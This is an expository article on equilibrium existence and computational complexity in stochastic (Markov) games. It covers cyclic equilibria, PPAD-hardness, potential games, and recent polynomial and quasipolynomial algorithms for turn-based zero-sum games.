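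The game's state is a number t between 0 and 1. From t, play moves either to a random point between t and 1 or straight to 1, where all payoffs are 0 forever. For players C and D, let W(t) be the discount factor times the pair of integrals of their expected payoffs from t to 1. The actions of C and D depend on W(t), and two other players respond to them. Those responses determine which game a third pair plays, and the equilibrium of that game pushes W away from zero as t increases. But W must be zero at t = 1, so the full game has no stationary equilibrium.

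This would fail if the two responding players were often indifferent, since they could then randomise and cancel the push. Levy and McLennan prevent this by tying these players' payoffs to a function of t as erratic as the path of a Brownian motion. W is an integral, so it is too smooth to follow such a path, and the players are almost never indifferent. The payoffs in this game can be continuous in the state, so continuity alone does not guarantee a stationary equilibrium.

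Weakening the definition to require an equilibrium only for a given starting distribution doesn't help either. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) shows that, in a game like this, a stationary equilibrium for a suitable starting distribution would imply one for all starting states. Equilibria that use memory do exist under standard conditions, so these games lack only a stationary equilibrium.

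### Long-run averages with several players

With average payoffs, stationary equilibria can fail to exist even in finite games. In the Big Match, Row's payoff jumps when the probability of playing top drops from a small positive value to zero, so best replies no longer have a closed graph.

*A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) constructs a finite two-player, turn-based game in which each player only wants play to remain within a certain set of states. The game has stationary ε-equilibria but no exact stationary equilibrium. The paper also cites a two-player recursive game by Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze that lacks even a stationary ε-equilibrium. In a recursive game, players receive payoffs only when play reaches an absorbing state.

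Researchers therefore look for approximate equilibria that may use memory, preferably ones that work in all sufficiently long games. They can start with the stationary equilibria that Fink's theorem gives for each discount rate λ, and let λ go to 0. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) uses this step and notes that one can choose the equilibria so that both the policies and the payoffs converge. The limiting policies may not be an equilibrium, as the Big Match shows, and the hard part is adding enough memory to turn them into an approximate one. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) proves that in two-player games the set of all stationary equilibrium payoffs also converges as the players become more patient. It also gives examples in which the set of all equilibrium payoffs, including those from policies with memory, does not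 converge.

Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has an approximate equilibrium for average payoffs. The players use almost stationary policies, and each watches how often the other chooses each action. If a player sees these frequencies drift too far from the plan, that player switches to a policy that holds the opponent to the lowest payoff possible. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (Flesch and Solan, 2022) extends the theorem to any bounded, measurable payoff that stays the same when a finite number of stages is removed from the start of play.

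In 1999, Solan proved equilibrium existence for three-player absorbing games, in which play can leave only one state. For more players, Neyman lists turn-based games among the solved cases. Sobel's 1971 work gives stationary equilibria in irreducible games. If a mediator may send each player a private signal at every step, every finite game with any number of players has an approximate correlated equilibrium. Without a mediator, the general question for three or more players was still open in 2026.

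The latest progress is on positive recursive absorbing games, in which players receive nothing until the game ends and then all receive a positive payoff. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) proves that approximate equilibria exist in many of these games, for any number of players. Earlier theorems covered games with up to three players, so the result is new for four or more.

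Their condition concerns the joint actions that never end the game. Link two of them if they differ in only one player's action, and split them into connected groups. The theorem applies if no group is rectangular, meaning that no group consists of all combinations of some set of actions for each player. Here are two cases with two players:

| | Game ends after | Joint actions that continue play | Rectangular? |
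|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint exit** | bottom and right only | top–left, top–right, bottom–left | No |
| **Quitting game** | any action except top–left | top–left | Yes |

Suppose each player would rather wait for a good outcome than end the game alone. If they all wait forever, they all get 0. In the joint-exit game, they can avoid this by ending the game together. If Row plays bottom and Column plays right, each with probability 0.01 at each step, the game lasts 10,000 steps on average and each player uses their rare action about 100 times. That is enough for the other player to check the frequency and punish a deviation. In a quitting game, a single use of the rare action ends play, so there is no frequency to check.

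Solan and Vieille build the equilibrium in blocks of steps, working backwards from a final block after which the game has almost certainly ended. In each block they compare the players' expected payoffs from continuing with the payoff each could get by ending the game alone.

- If, however the players keep the game going, someone would rather end it, then the one-step game has an equilibrium that ends play with positive probability. The players use that.
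- If nobody wants to end the game but one player is indifferent, that player ends it with a small total probability over the block.
- If everyone strictly prefers to continue, the players use a joint exit, which exists because no group is rectangular.

The resulting policies change from block to block and depend on whether a player has deviated, so they are not stationary. In a companion paper, Solan and Vieille use public random signals to extend the result to all positive recursive games, including those with many non-absorbing states.

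No one knows whether every quitting game with many players has an approximate equilibrium, although Solan and Vieille found conditions in 2001 under which one exists. *A Stochastic Game without Approximate Equilibria* (2023) conjectures that some quitting game has none, and that the same is true of some three-player stochastic game, perhaps with infinitely many states.

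## Why does value iteration fail when aims differ, and what works instead?

Shapley's operator uses a single value for each stage game, but a general-sum game has no such value. The natural extension is to find a Nash equilibrium of each stage game and use each player's equilibrium payoff as the new estimate of that player's value. This is ordinary value iteration when the game is zero-sum, but it may never converge in other games.

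One problem is that a stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the players need a rule for choosing among them. In the repair game, value iteration leads to different stationary equilibria depending on whether the rule favours the stage-game equilibrium in which Column repairs.

Even if everyone accepts a rule for selecting an equilibrium, a second problem remains, because a small change in the game can make equilibrium payoffs jump. Suppose only Row has a choice in some state. Top gives Row 1 and Column 0, and bottom gives Row 1 + δ and Column 3. At δ = 0.01 Row plays bottom and Column gets 3. At δ = −0.01 Row plays top and Column gets 0. A change of 0.02 in one entry therefore changes Column's payoff by 3. No selection rule can prevent this, because there is only one equilibrium on either side of the tie. Such jumps can't happen in a zero-sum game, because when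 Row is nearly indifferent between two outcomes, Column is too. The contraction proof depends on payoffs not jumping in this way.

Hu and Wellman proved that Nash-Q, a version of this method that learns from experience, converges, but Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* that the conditions are narrow. Either every stage game that comes up must have an outcome that is best for all players, or every one must have a saddle point, and the players must consistently choose equilibria of that type. In effect, this limits the theorem to common-payoff and zero-sum games.

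### Two games with the same stage games

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that the trouble goes deeper than convergence. Their example is turn-based, with two states and γ = ¾:

| State | Who chooses | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row | Row 1, Column 0, stay in state 1 | Row 0, Column 3, go to state 2 |
| 2 | Column | Row 3, Column 1, stay in state 2 | Row 0, Column 0, go to state 1 |

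This game has no pure stationary equilibrium. If Column keeps, Row prefers to send (9 against 4). If Row sends, Column prefers to send (about 5.1 against 4). If Column sends, Row prefers to keep (4 against 0). If Row keeps, Column prefers to keep (4 against 0), and the cycle repeats. Both players must therefore randomise, which is never necessary in a zero-sum turn-based game.

In the only stationary equilibrium, Row sends with probability ⅔ and Column with probability 5/12. Column's probability q must make Row indifferent between keeping and sending in state 1. Keeping forever is worth 4 to Row, so sending must also be worth 4, and state 2 must be worth 4/γ = 16/3. From state 2, Row expects 3 + ¾ · 16/3 = 7 if Column keeps and ¾ · 4 = 3 if Column sends. So 7 − 4q = 16/3, which gives q = 5/12.

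In their slides *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005) add 1 to Row's payoff for sending in state 1 and to Row's payoff when Column keeps in state 2. For Row to be indifferent in state 1, state 2 must now be worth only 4, because 1 + ¾ · 4 = 4. In state 2, Row then expects 4 + ¾ · 4 = 7 if Column keeps and 3 if Column sends, as before. Every other entry in the two stage games is also unchanged, for both players. But the equation for q is now 7 − 4q = 4, so Column sends with probability ¾.

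The two games therefore have identical stage games at equilibrium (reinforcement learning researchers call the entries action values, or Q-values) but different equilibria. A method that derives its policy from the stage games alone must return the same policy for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. In state 2, the stage game gives Column a payoff of 4 for either action, so any mix is an equilibrium there. The full game requires the mix that makes Row indifferent one state earlier, but the stage game in state 2 doesn't include that condition. Under Shapley's theorem, by contrast, any optimal mixed actions from the separate stage games combine into an optimal policy.

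Zinkevich and colleagues acknowledge that a method that also stored the values of the states could tell the two games apart. But it would still need to find those values, and they prove that in the original game, value iteration from 0 doesn't converge to the equilibrium values under any rule for selecting equilibria.

### Cyclic equilibria

After a few rounds of value iteration in this game, the players' choices repeat every five rounds, and the guesses approach a cycle of the same length. The policy from round n is the one to use with n steps to go, so reading the cycle backwards gives a plan of play. The table gives the payoffs in the limit. Each pair shows what the player who moves would get from keeping and from sending, if everyone follows the plan afterwards.

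| Phase | Row in state 1 | Keep / send | Column in state 2 | Keep / send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | 5.19 / 5.13 | keep | 4.37 / 2.62 |
| 2 | keep | 5.59 / 3.84 | keep | 4.49 / 3.49 |
| 3 | keep | 6.12 / 3.43 | send | 4.53 / 4.66 |
| 4 | send | 5.57 / 6.82 | send | 4.21 / 4.71 |
| 5 | send | 4.89 / 6.10 | keep | 4.28 / 1.96 |

After phase 5 the players return to phase 1. The planned action is the better one in every phase, so no player can gain by deviating at a single step. With discounting, it follows that no player can gain by any deviation. Zinkevich and colleagues call this plan a cyclic equilibrium, which is a finite list of stationary policies that the players use in rotation. The players need only the state and a shared clock, so they don't have to watch each other, and the plan contains no threats.

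The guesses are bounded, so two of them must eventually differ by at most ε. If those two are k rounds apart, the k policies in between form a cyclic plan from which nobody can gain more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating. If the selection rule uses correlated equilibria, a referee recommends the actions in each phase. The paper left open how many rounds this takes and how long the cycle is.

Zinkevich and colleagues tested value iteration on random games with γ = 0.75 and deterministic transitions. In turn-based games with two to five states, it settled on a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of cases, counting a stationary policy as a cycle of length one. Nearly half of the games in which it did not find a stationary equilibrium had no pure stationary equilibrium. Games with simultaneous choices were harder. With ten states and three actions per player, in 26% of the games none of the selection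 rules found a stationary equilibrium, though the rule that maximises the players' total payoff reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

*Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) gives a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic. By Fink's theorem, no finite game with discounted payoffs can have this property.

### What PPAD means

Complexity theory gives strong evidence that no algorithm can find stationary equilibria in polynomial time in general. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

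The usual evidence of hardness, NP-completeness, applies most naturally to yes-or-no questions, and here the answer to "is there an equilibrium?" is always yes. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems of this kind. Its defining problem has a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program computes any point's neighbours. One known point has an arrow out but none in. If we follow the arrows from there, we can never return to a visited point, because that point would need a second arrow in, or the starting point would need a first. The path must therefore end, since there are finitely many points. The task is to find its end or the end of some other path. Following the arrows always works, but if 100 bits label each point, the path may have around 10³⁰ steps.

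PPAD contains the search problems that we can translate into this one in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it in this way, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Approximating a Brouwer fixed point and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game are both PPAD-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for them all. These results concern the worst case, so many particular games may still be easy.

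### How hard is a stationary equilibrium?

Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, proved that approximating a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Hardness is immediate, because a Markov game with one state and γ = 0 is a matrix game. The work lies in showing that many states and an infinite future make the problem no harder than that. Fink's proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which generally doesn't help to place a problem in PPAD, so Deng and colleagues use Brouwer's. For each player i, state s and action a, let g(s, a) be what the player would gain by playing a once and then returning to the current policy, or 0 if this gains nothing. Replace each probability by

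(πᵢ(a | s) + g(s, a)) / (1 + Σ g(s, b)),

where the sum runs over the player's actions b. This shifts probability towards profitable actions. It leaves the policies unchanged exactly when no action is profitable, which is to say at a stationary equilibrium. The map is continuous, with an explicit bound on how fast it can change, and a point that it barely moves is an approximate equilibrium. So an approximate Brouwer fixed point is enough.

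In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) could not verify one step in a 2021 preprint of this proof. Their own proof that the problem is in PPAD assumes that 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε are at most polynomial in the size of the game.

Jin and colleagues proved that turn-based games are PPAD-hard too, although only one player has a choice in each stage game. This holds for any fixed γ with ½ ≤ γ < 1, even if each player controls a single state and has non-zero payoffs in at most four states. Their games need many players, but Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) showed independently in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that two are enough.

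Daskalakis and colleagues also considered a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and recommends to each player their part of it, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations and play their own policy. In a matrix game, one linear program finds such an equilibrium. But in a turn-based Markov game only one player acts in each state, so the mediator has nothing to correlate, and a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is just a stationary Nash equilibrium. Finding one is therefore also PPAD-hard, even with two players, a fixed discount factor and a fixed accuracy. That result is for equilibria that hold from every starting state. If the equilibrium need hold only on average over a starting distribution, hardness at a fixed accuracy depends on an unproved conjecture, "PCP for PPAD".

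### When one player controls the transitions

This argument left open whether mediation helps in games where a mediator has a role. An obvious candidate was the single-controller game, in which one player's actions alone determine the transitions. Its zero-sum version reduces to one linear program. For the general-sum version, classical methods find a stationary Nash equilibrium in finitely many steps, but they don't run in polynomial time.

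In July 2026, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, proved that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium remains PPAD-complete in single-controller games. Two players with two actions each are enough, for any fixed γ from 1/16 up to but not including 1. The required accuracy depends on the definition of equilibrium:

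- If the equilibrium must hold from every state, the problem is hard at a fixed accuracy, without any conjecture. At γ = 1/16 the proof covers every error below 1/65,536, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and totals multiplied by 1 − γ.
- If it need hold only on average over a starting distribution, the problem is hard at a fixed accuracy provided that the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true.
- In that second case, without the conjecture, the proof covers only errors below a constant divided by the square of the number of states.

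The proof starts from the PPAD-complete problem Pure-Circuit. The wires between a circuit's gates may form loops, and the solver must label each node 0, 1 or undefined so that every gate's rule holds. Each node becomes a state of the game. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller earns 1 whenever the second player plays 1. The node's label is 0 if the second player plays 1 with probability at most ¼, and 1 if that probability is at least ¾.

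At the output node of a NOT gate with γ = 1/16, the controller's action 0 leads to the input node's state, and action 1 leads to an absorbing state worth ½. An input with label 0 is worth at most 19/64 to the controller, so the controller almost always plays 1, and the second player does best by copying the controller. An input with label 1 is worth at least 45/64, so the controller plays 0. Either way, the output gets the opposite label. The other gates work similarly, so any sufficiently accurate equilibrium solves the puzzle.

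Farina and colleagues note that two related problems are easy. In the first, only the actions of players other than the controller affect the payoffs. Those players can find a coarse correlated equilibrium in each state separately, because their actions don't affect later states, and the controller then solves a Markov decision process. In the second, the mediator may draw a complete stationary policy for every player at the start and keep to it. The recommendations in different states are then linked, whereas a stationary mediator has to draw new ones at every visit.

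### Letting policies depend on time

When the horizon is finite and known, backward induction gives an equilibrium from every state at every time, whatever the players' aims, provided that all players use the same equilibrium of each stage game. Jumps in the payoffs do no harm, because nothing has to converge.

How much work this takes depends on the stage games. At each state and step, a turn-based game needs one comparison of actions, and a coarse correlated equilibrium needs one linear program. When players choose simultaneously, finding a Nash equilibrium of each stage game is PPAD-complete.

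| | Time-dependent policies, finite horizon | Stationary policies, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash, simultaneous choices** | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| **Nash, turn-based** | Polynomial | PPAD-complete |
| **Coarse correlated** | Polynomial | PPAD-complete |

A discounted game without a known end is almost as easy, because its distant future hardly matters. Daskalakis and colleagues solve it for ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps and let the players do anything afterwards. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 47 steps, and all later payoffs together make up less than 1% of the largest possible discounted total. So in turn-based and mediated games, the hard part is finding a policy that the players can repeat at every step. Avoiding this requires a shared clock and a separate table of actions for each step, or about 4,600 tables at γ = 0.999 and the same ε.

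### Common payoffs

If all players receive the same payoff at every step, we can treat them as a single decision-maker who chooses joint actions. The game is then a Markov decision process, and the best joint action replaces the Nash equilibrium in each stage game. The operator is again a contraction, so value iteration converges to the highest payoff that any joint policy can achieve. Some pure stationary joint policy achieves this payoff, and that policy is an equilibrium because no player can improve on the common maximum. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) proved in *Correlated Q-Learning* that, for these games and for zero-sum games, some variants of a learning method based on correlated equilibria converge to a stationary correlated equilibrium.

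The guarantee covers the computation, not what separate players will do with it. If several joint actions are optimal, two players may pick parts of different ones. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with these common payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Centre** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Top and left is the best outcome. But a Row player who expects Column to choose at random gets −3.3 on average from top, −4.7 from centre and 1.3 from bottom. If both players reason this way, they end up at bottom and right with a payoff of 4. A central planner can tell them to play top and left.

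### Markov potential games

The players' payoffs don't have to be equal, as long as their incentives line up. In a Markov potential game, there is a single function Φ of the joint policy and the starting state that tracks every player's gains. Whenever one player i switches from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep to π₋ᵢ,

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

from every starting state, where Vᵢ is player i's expected discounted payoff. Common-payoff games are the special case in which Φ is the common payoff.

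Such a game always has a pure stationary equilibrium. There are finitely many combinations of pure stationary policies, and any combination with the highest average of Φ over the starting states is an equilibrium. If a player could gain by deviating from it in some starting state, that player's best reply would raise Φ there without lowering it elsewhere, so the average would not have been the highest. For the same reason, if players take turns switching to best replies, Φ rises with every profitable switch and the process must end at an equilibrium. That equilibrium may not be the best one, and reaching it can take many switches.

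In policy gradient, every player repeatedly adjusts their own policy a little in the direction that raises their own payoff. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) cites a proof that, with exact gradients, this method reaches an ε-equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². A related method needs only about 1/ε rounds under an extra condition on the gap between the best action and the rest.

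The condition on Φ is demanding, and the game of Zinkevich and colleagues fails it even though only one player has a choice in each stage game. Its four profitable switches lead back to the original joint policy, so Φ would have to rise four times and end up unchanged. A looser version allows the two sides of the equation to differ by up to α. A joint policy that maximises Φ from a given start is then an equilibrium to within α from that start. Some congestion models, in which players compete for shared resources, satisfy this version.

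### Other tractable classes

Jin and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based games in which each player controls the only state where they receive payoffs, and all these payoffs have the same sign. Such a game always has a pure stationary equilibrium, and approximate best replies lead to it. Suitably rescaling the payoffs gives the game a potential. If the transitions are also deterministic, another algorithm finds an exact equilibrium. Turn-based games with a fixed number of states are tractable as well, but simultaneous-choice games are PPAD-hard even with one state.

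Some games with more than two players behave like zero-sum games. In a polymatrix zero-sum game, each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player interactions, and all players' payoffs add up to zero. When one player controls the transitions of such a game, a coarse correlated equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium if each player keeps their own action probabilities from it and randomises independently. Farina and colleagues report that a time-dependent Nash equilibrium can therefore be computed in polynomial time. A form of policy gradient also converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium in any single-controller game where coarse correlated equilibria yield Nash equilibria in this way.

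## How hard is it to solve a zero-sum Markov game exactly?

When γ is fixed, value iteration approximates the value in polynomial time, because each further decimal place takes the same number of rounds. But if γ is part of the input, it can be very close to 1 and still take few bits to write. For example, γ = 1 − 2⁻³⁰ takes about 30 bits. With this γ, value iteration from 0 needs about five billion rounds to come within 1% of the value, even in a game with one state, no choices and a constant payoff. Each further bit doubles the number of rounds.

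If a turn-based game has rational data, its value is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have limited length, so a close enough approximation determines it exactly. When players choose simultaneously, the value may be irrational. If it is extremely close to some threshold, an approximation may not show which side it is on.

### Policy iteration at a fixed discount factor

An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, however many digits the payoffs and probabilities have. Yinyu Ye proved that policy iteration has this property for Markov decision processes with any fixed discount factor γ. With n states and m actions in total, it takes O(mn/(1−γ) · log(n/(1−γ))) rounds. In *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (2010), Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick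 improved this bound and extended the result to two players.

This is because policy iteration keeps permanently discarding bad actions. In Hoffman and Karp's method, let w be the most that Row can win against Column's current policy. Let ρ be the extra amount that Column loses by using the worst action in that policy once and playing optimally afterwards. Extra losses of at most ρ at every step add up to at most ρ/(1−γ) after discounting, so w is within ρ/(1−γ) of the value v. But any later policy that still uses the worst action makes Column lose at least ρ more than optimal play would in that state.

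Each round multiplies the gap between w and v by at most γ. After k rounds the gap is at most γᵏρ/(1−γ), and once this is below ρ, Column cannot choose the worst action again. At γ = 0.9 that takes 22 rounds, so every 22 rounds eliminate at least one more of Column's actions, until only optimal ones are left. The number of rounds does not depend on the size of the payoffs, but it grows as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1 − 2⁻³⁰ the bound allows more than twenty billion rounds per action.

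### Turn-based games without discounting

Most research on γ near 1 concerns turn-based games with no discounting. In a deterministic average-payoff game, usually called a mean-payoff game, the states are points on a graph. The player who owns the current state chooses an arrow to follow, and each arrow carries a payoff. If both players use pure stationary policies, play eventually repeats a cycle forever, so the long-run average payoff is the average over that cycle. A stochastic average-payoff game also has chance states, where a random draw picks the arrow. A simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon introduced, has chance states too, but one player tries to reach a target state and the other tries to prevent it.

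*On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) proves that simple stochastic games can be solved in polynomial time if and only if stochastic average-payoff games can. Turning a simple stochastic game into an average-payoff game is easy. If the payoff is 1 per step at the target and 0 everywhere else, the average payoff is the probability of reaching the target.

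We can show the other direction using discounting. For γ close enough to 1, policies that are optimal in the discounted game are also optimal for average payoffs. We scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and stop the game after each step with probability 1 − γ. If the game stops after a payoff of r, play moves to the target with probability r and to a losing state otherwise. The probability of reaching the target is then (1−γ) Σ γⁿ⁻¹ E[rₙ], which is the discounted payoff. The required γ can be exponentially close to 1, even with one player and one chance state, but writing it down takes only polynomially many bits.

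For decades these games had no known polynomial-time algorithm, even though the question of whether a state is worth at least z to Row is in both NP and coNP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. An optimal pure stationary policy for Row proves a "yes", because once we fix it, only Column has choices left and a one-player algorithm can check the result. An optimal policy for Column proves a "no" in the same way. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, call the deterministic version one of the simplest combinatorial problems in both classes without a known polynomial-time algorithm. It is unlikely to be NP-complete, since every problem in NP would then also have short proofs of "no".

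Dorfman and Zwick also proved that in games with average payoffs, finding optimal policies from known values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. This is true even if one player's optimal policy is also known. Discounted games are easier in this respect because the values give the stage games, and the stage games give optimal policies. With average payoffs, the payoffs drop out of the equation that links the values, so if every state is worth 0, every action looks equally good.

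### How slow value iteration can be

Suppose a lone player can take a payoff of W now and 0 forever after, or 0 now and 1 at every later step. The second choice has the higher long-run average payoff. But with n steps to go, the first is worth W and the second n − 1, so value iteration selects the wrong choice for at least W rounds. If W = 2³⁰, which takes only about 30 bits to write, that is more than a billion rounds. In 1996 Zwick and Paterson used value iteration to solve deterministic games in time polynomial in the number of states and the largest payoff. This bound is exponential in the number of digits in the largest payoff, and the example shows that value iteration can take that long.

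Chance states can cause the same delay without any large numbers. Suppose a fair coin decides every move and the target is 30 heads in a row. The game has about 30 states, and every transition probability is ½. Play reaches the target with probability 1. After n iterations, value iteration from 0 gives the probability of reaching the target within n steps, which passes one half only after about 1.5 billion iterations.

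The first example depends on a near-tie, since the two long-run averages differ by only 1/W when the payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Smoothed analysis studies how an algorithm performs on the worst possible game after random noise slightly changes the payoffs. The noise makes near-ties unlikely. In October 2026, two groups independently found algorithms that run in polynomial time in this sense for deterministic discounted and average-payoff games on any graph. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo published theirs in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026), and Loff and Skomra published theirs in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026). An earlier result by Loff and Skomra covered only a restricted class of graphs.

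### The algorithms of 2026

In 1995, Walter Ludwig published a randomised subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games, so the claim in some older texts that only exponential algorithms are known for these games is out of date. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) describes the first deterministic subexponential algorithm, by Feodorov and Haslebacher. For a game with n states, its running time is the input size raised to a power of order √n.

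On October 5, 2026, OpenAI released the preprint *Turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games in deterministic quasipolynomial time*. An unreleased internal model produced it and the many other results that Lance Fortnow catalogues in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Lu, Xiao and Fang report in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) that the algorithm finds the states with nonnegative value in any turn-based stochastic average-payoff game. For an input of L bits, it takes 2^O((log L)²) bit operations. If we ignore the constant in the exponent, an input of 1,000 bits takes about 10³⁰ operations, compared with 10³⁰¹ for an algorithm that takes 2^L operations.

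A test for whether each state's value is nonnegative is enough to find the exact values. Subtracting z from every payoff lets the same test identify the states whose value is at least z. Binary search over z then narrows the range for each value until only one possible fraction is left.

Soleymani and Farina (2026) say in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* that OpenAI's algorithm relies on the monotonicity of the Shapley operator T, meaning that raising a guess in any state never lowers T's output. Monotonicity is useful because, at γ = 1, if a guess f satisfies Tf ≥ f in every state, then no state has a negative average value. Applying T repeatedly never takes the totals below f, so the average per step cannot settle below 0.

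Soleymani and Farina's own algorithm, also from October, does not need monotonicity. It works for any map that shrinks the largest difference between two guesses, so it can also approximate the values of discounted games with simultaneous choices. It keeps a cube of guesses that must contain v, with one dimension per state. In each round, it moves one of the two faces in each dimension inwards by an eighth of the cube's width. Each extra decimal place of accuracy takes about 17 rounds, whatever γ is.

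The hard part is choosing a face that is safe to move. The algorithm splits the states into two halves, fixes the guesses for one half at the centre of the cube, and solves the smaller problem for the other half. It then swaps the halves and repeats. The combined result is reliable only for faces that are extremely close to v, so the algorithm repeats the test on many different boxes and takes a weighted majority vote, a technique known in machine learning as boosting. These nested calls make the running time quasipolynomial.

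### Polynomial time

OpenAI's preprint *Strongly polynomial linear programming*, of November 24, contains a faster search, which Lu and colleagues adapt to fixed points. Suppose a guess x is too low in state s by an amount u, and no other state has a larger error. Since T shrinks errors by the factor γ,

(Tx)(s) ≥ v(s) − γu = x(s) + (1−γ)u.

So T moves the guess in the right direction in the worst state, but may move it in the wrong direction in other states. Nobody knows in advance which state is the worst.

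The search gets round this by simulating a market. Each trader stands for a set of guesses about the values of a few states and starts with one unit of wealth. The algorithm chooses the next x as prices that balance the traders' demands, applies T, and observes the direction of change in every state. Traders whose guesses fit these directions gain wealth and the others lose it, but the total never rises. If the search ended far from v, some traders with correct guesses would own more than the total, which is impossible. The algorithm can handle the enormous number of traders by grouping those that behave alike. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, the number of digits required, and the number of digits in 1 − γ.

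Soleymani and Farina had pointed out in October that an algorithm with these properties would solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time. The equivalences above extend this result to every turn-based zero-sum game with discounted or average payoffs. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based zero-sum stochastic games among the advances of late November. Dorfman and Zwick's statement that no such algorithm is known was correct in October but is now out of date.

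As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, earlier polynomial-time methods for linear programming needed more operations when the data had more digits, but the method in the November preprint's main theorem does not. Discounted Markov decision processes and single-controller games reduce to linear programs, so both now have strongly polynomial algorithms at every γ.

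For general turn-based games, the running time still depends on the number of digits. Lu and colleagues remove this dependence when there are few chance states. Their algorithm takes N^O(2^k) operations however large the payoffs are, where k is the number of chance states and N is 2 plus the total number of states and arrows. When k = 0, it is a strongly polynomial algorithm for deterministic average-payoff games.

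For a deterministic game, suppose first that γ is below 1. The algorithm keeps a policy for each player, which gives a lower and an upper bound on every value. In each round it runs the market search around the midpoint of the bounds and changes the players' actions wherever that improves a bound. This at least halves the largest gap. With halving alone, the number of rounds might grow with the number of digits in the payoffs. But play in a deterministic game follows a path and then repeats a cycle, so every bound is a combination of a few discounted payoffs. The possible gaps therefore fall into polynomially many bands, and repeated halving crosses each band in polynomially many rounds. Below the lowest band the only possible gap is 0, and both policies are then optimal.

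The algorithm replaces a chance state with a final state of unknown value x and runs the solver for k − 1 chance states with x left as a symbol. Whenever the solver compares two quantities, the answer depends on whether the true x is above or below some number y. The algorithm determines which by solving the smaller game with x = y and checking whether the original chance state would then be worth more or less than y. Each comparison therefore requires another run of the smaller solver, so adding a chance state roughly squares the running time, and ten chance states multiply the exponent by about a thousand. Finally, the algorithm calculates a γ so close to 1 that the discounted optimal policies are also optimal for average payoffs.

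### Simultaneous choices

Discounted games with simultaneous choices also benefit from the market search. Linear programming evaluates T, so we can approximate the values in time polynomial in the number of digits of 1 − γ. With average or reachability payoffs this is no longer enough, as the following game shows. Row starts at the bottom of a ladder and wins by climbing off the top. On each rung the players face this table:

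| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | Row loses | Row climbs one rung |
| **Row: bottom** | Row climbs one rung | Row returns to the first rung |

Row can win with probability close to 1 by playing top rarely, but the probability of top must be above 0 on every rung, because otherwise Column could play right there and Row would never get past it. To keep the risk of losing near 1%, Row plays top with probability 0.01 on the last rung. If Column plays right on the last rung and left on the rung below, Row needs about 100 attempts at the last rung and risks losing on the lower rung before each one, so the probability of top on the lower rung must be about 0.0001. On the next rung down it is 10⁻⁸, and it is squared again with each further rung down. With 20 rungs, the probability on the first has more than a million zeros after the decimal point.

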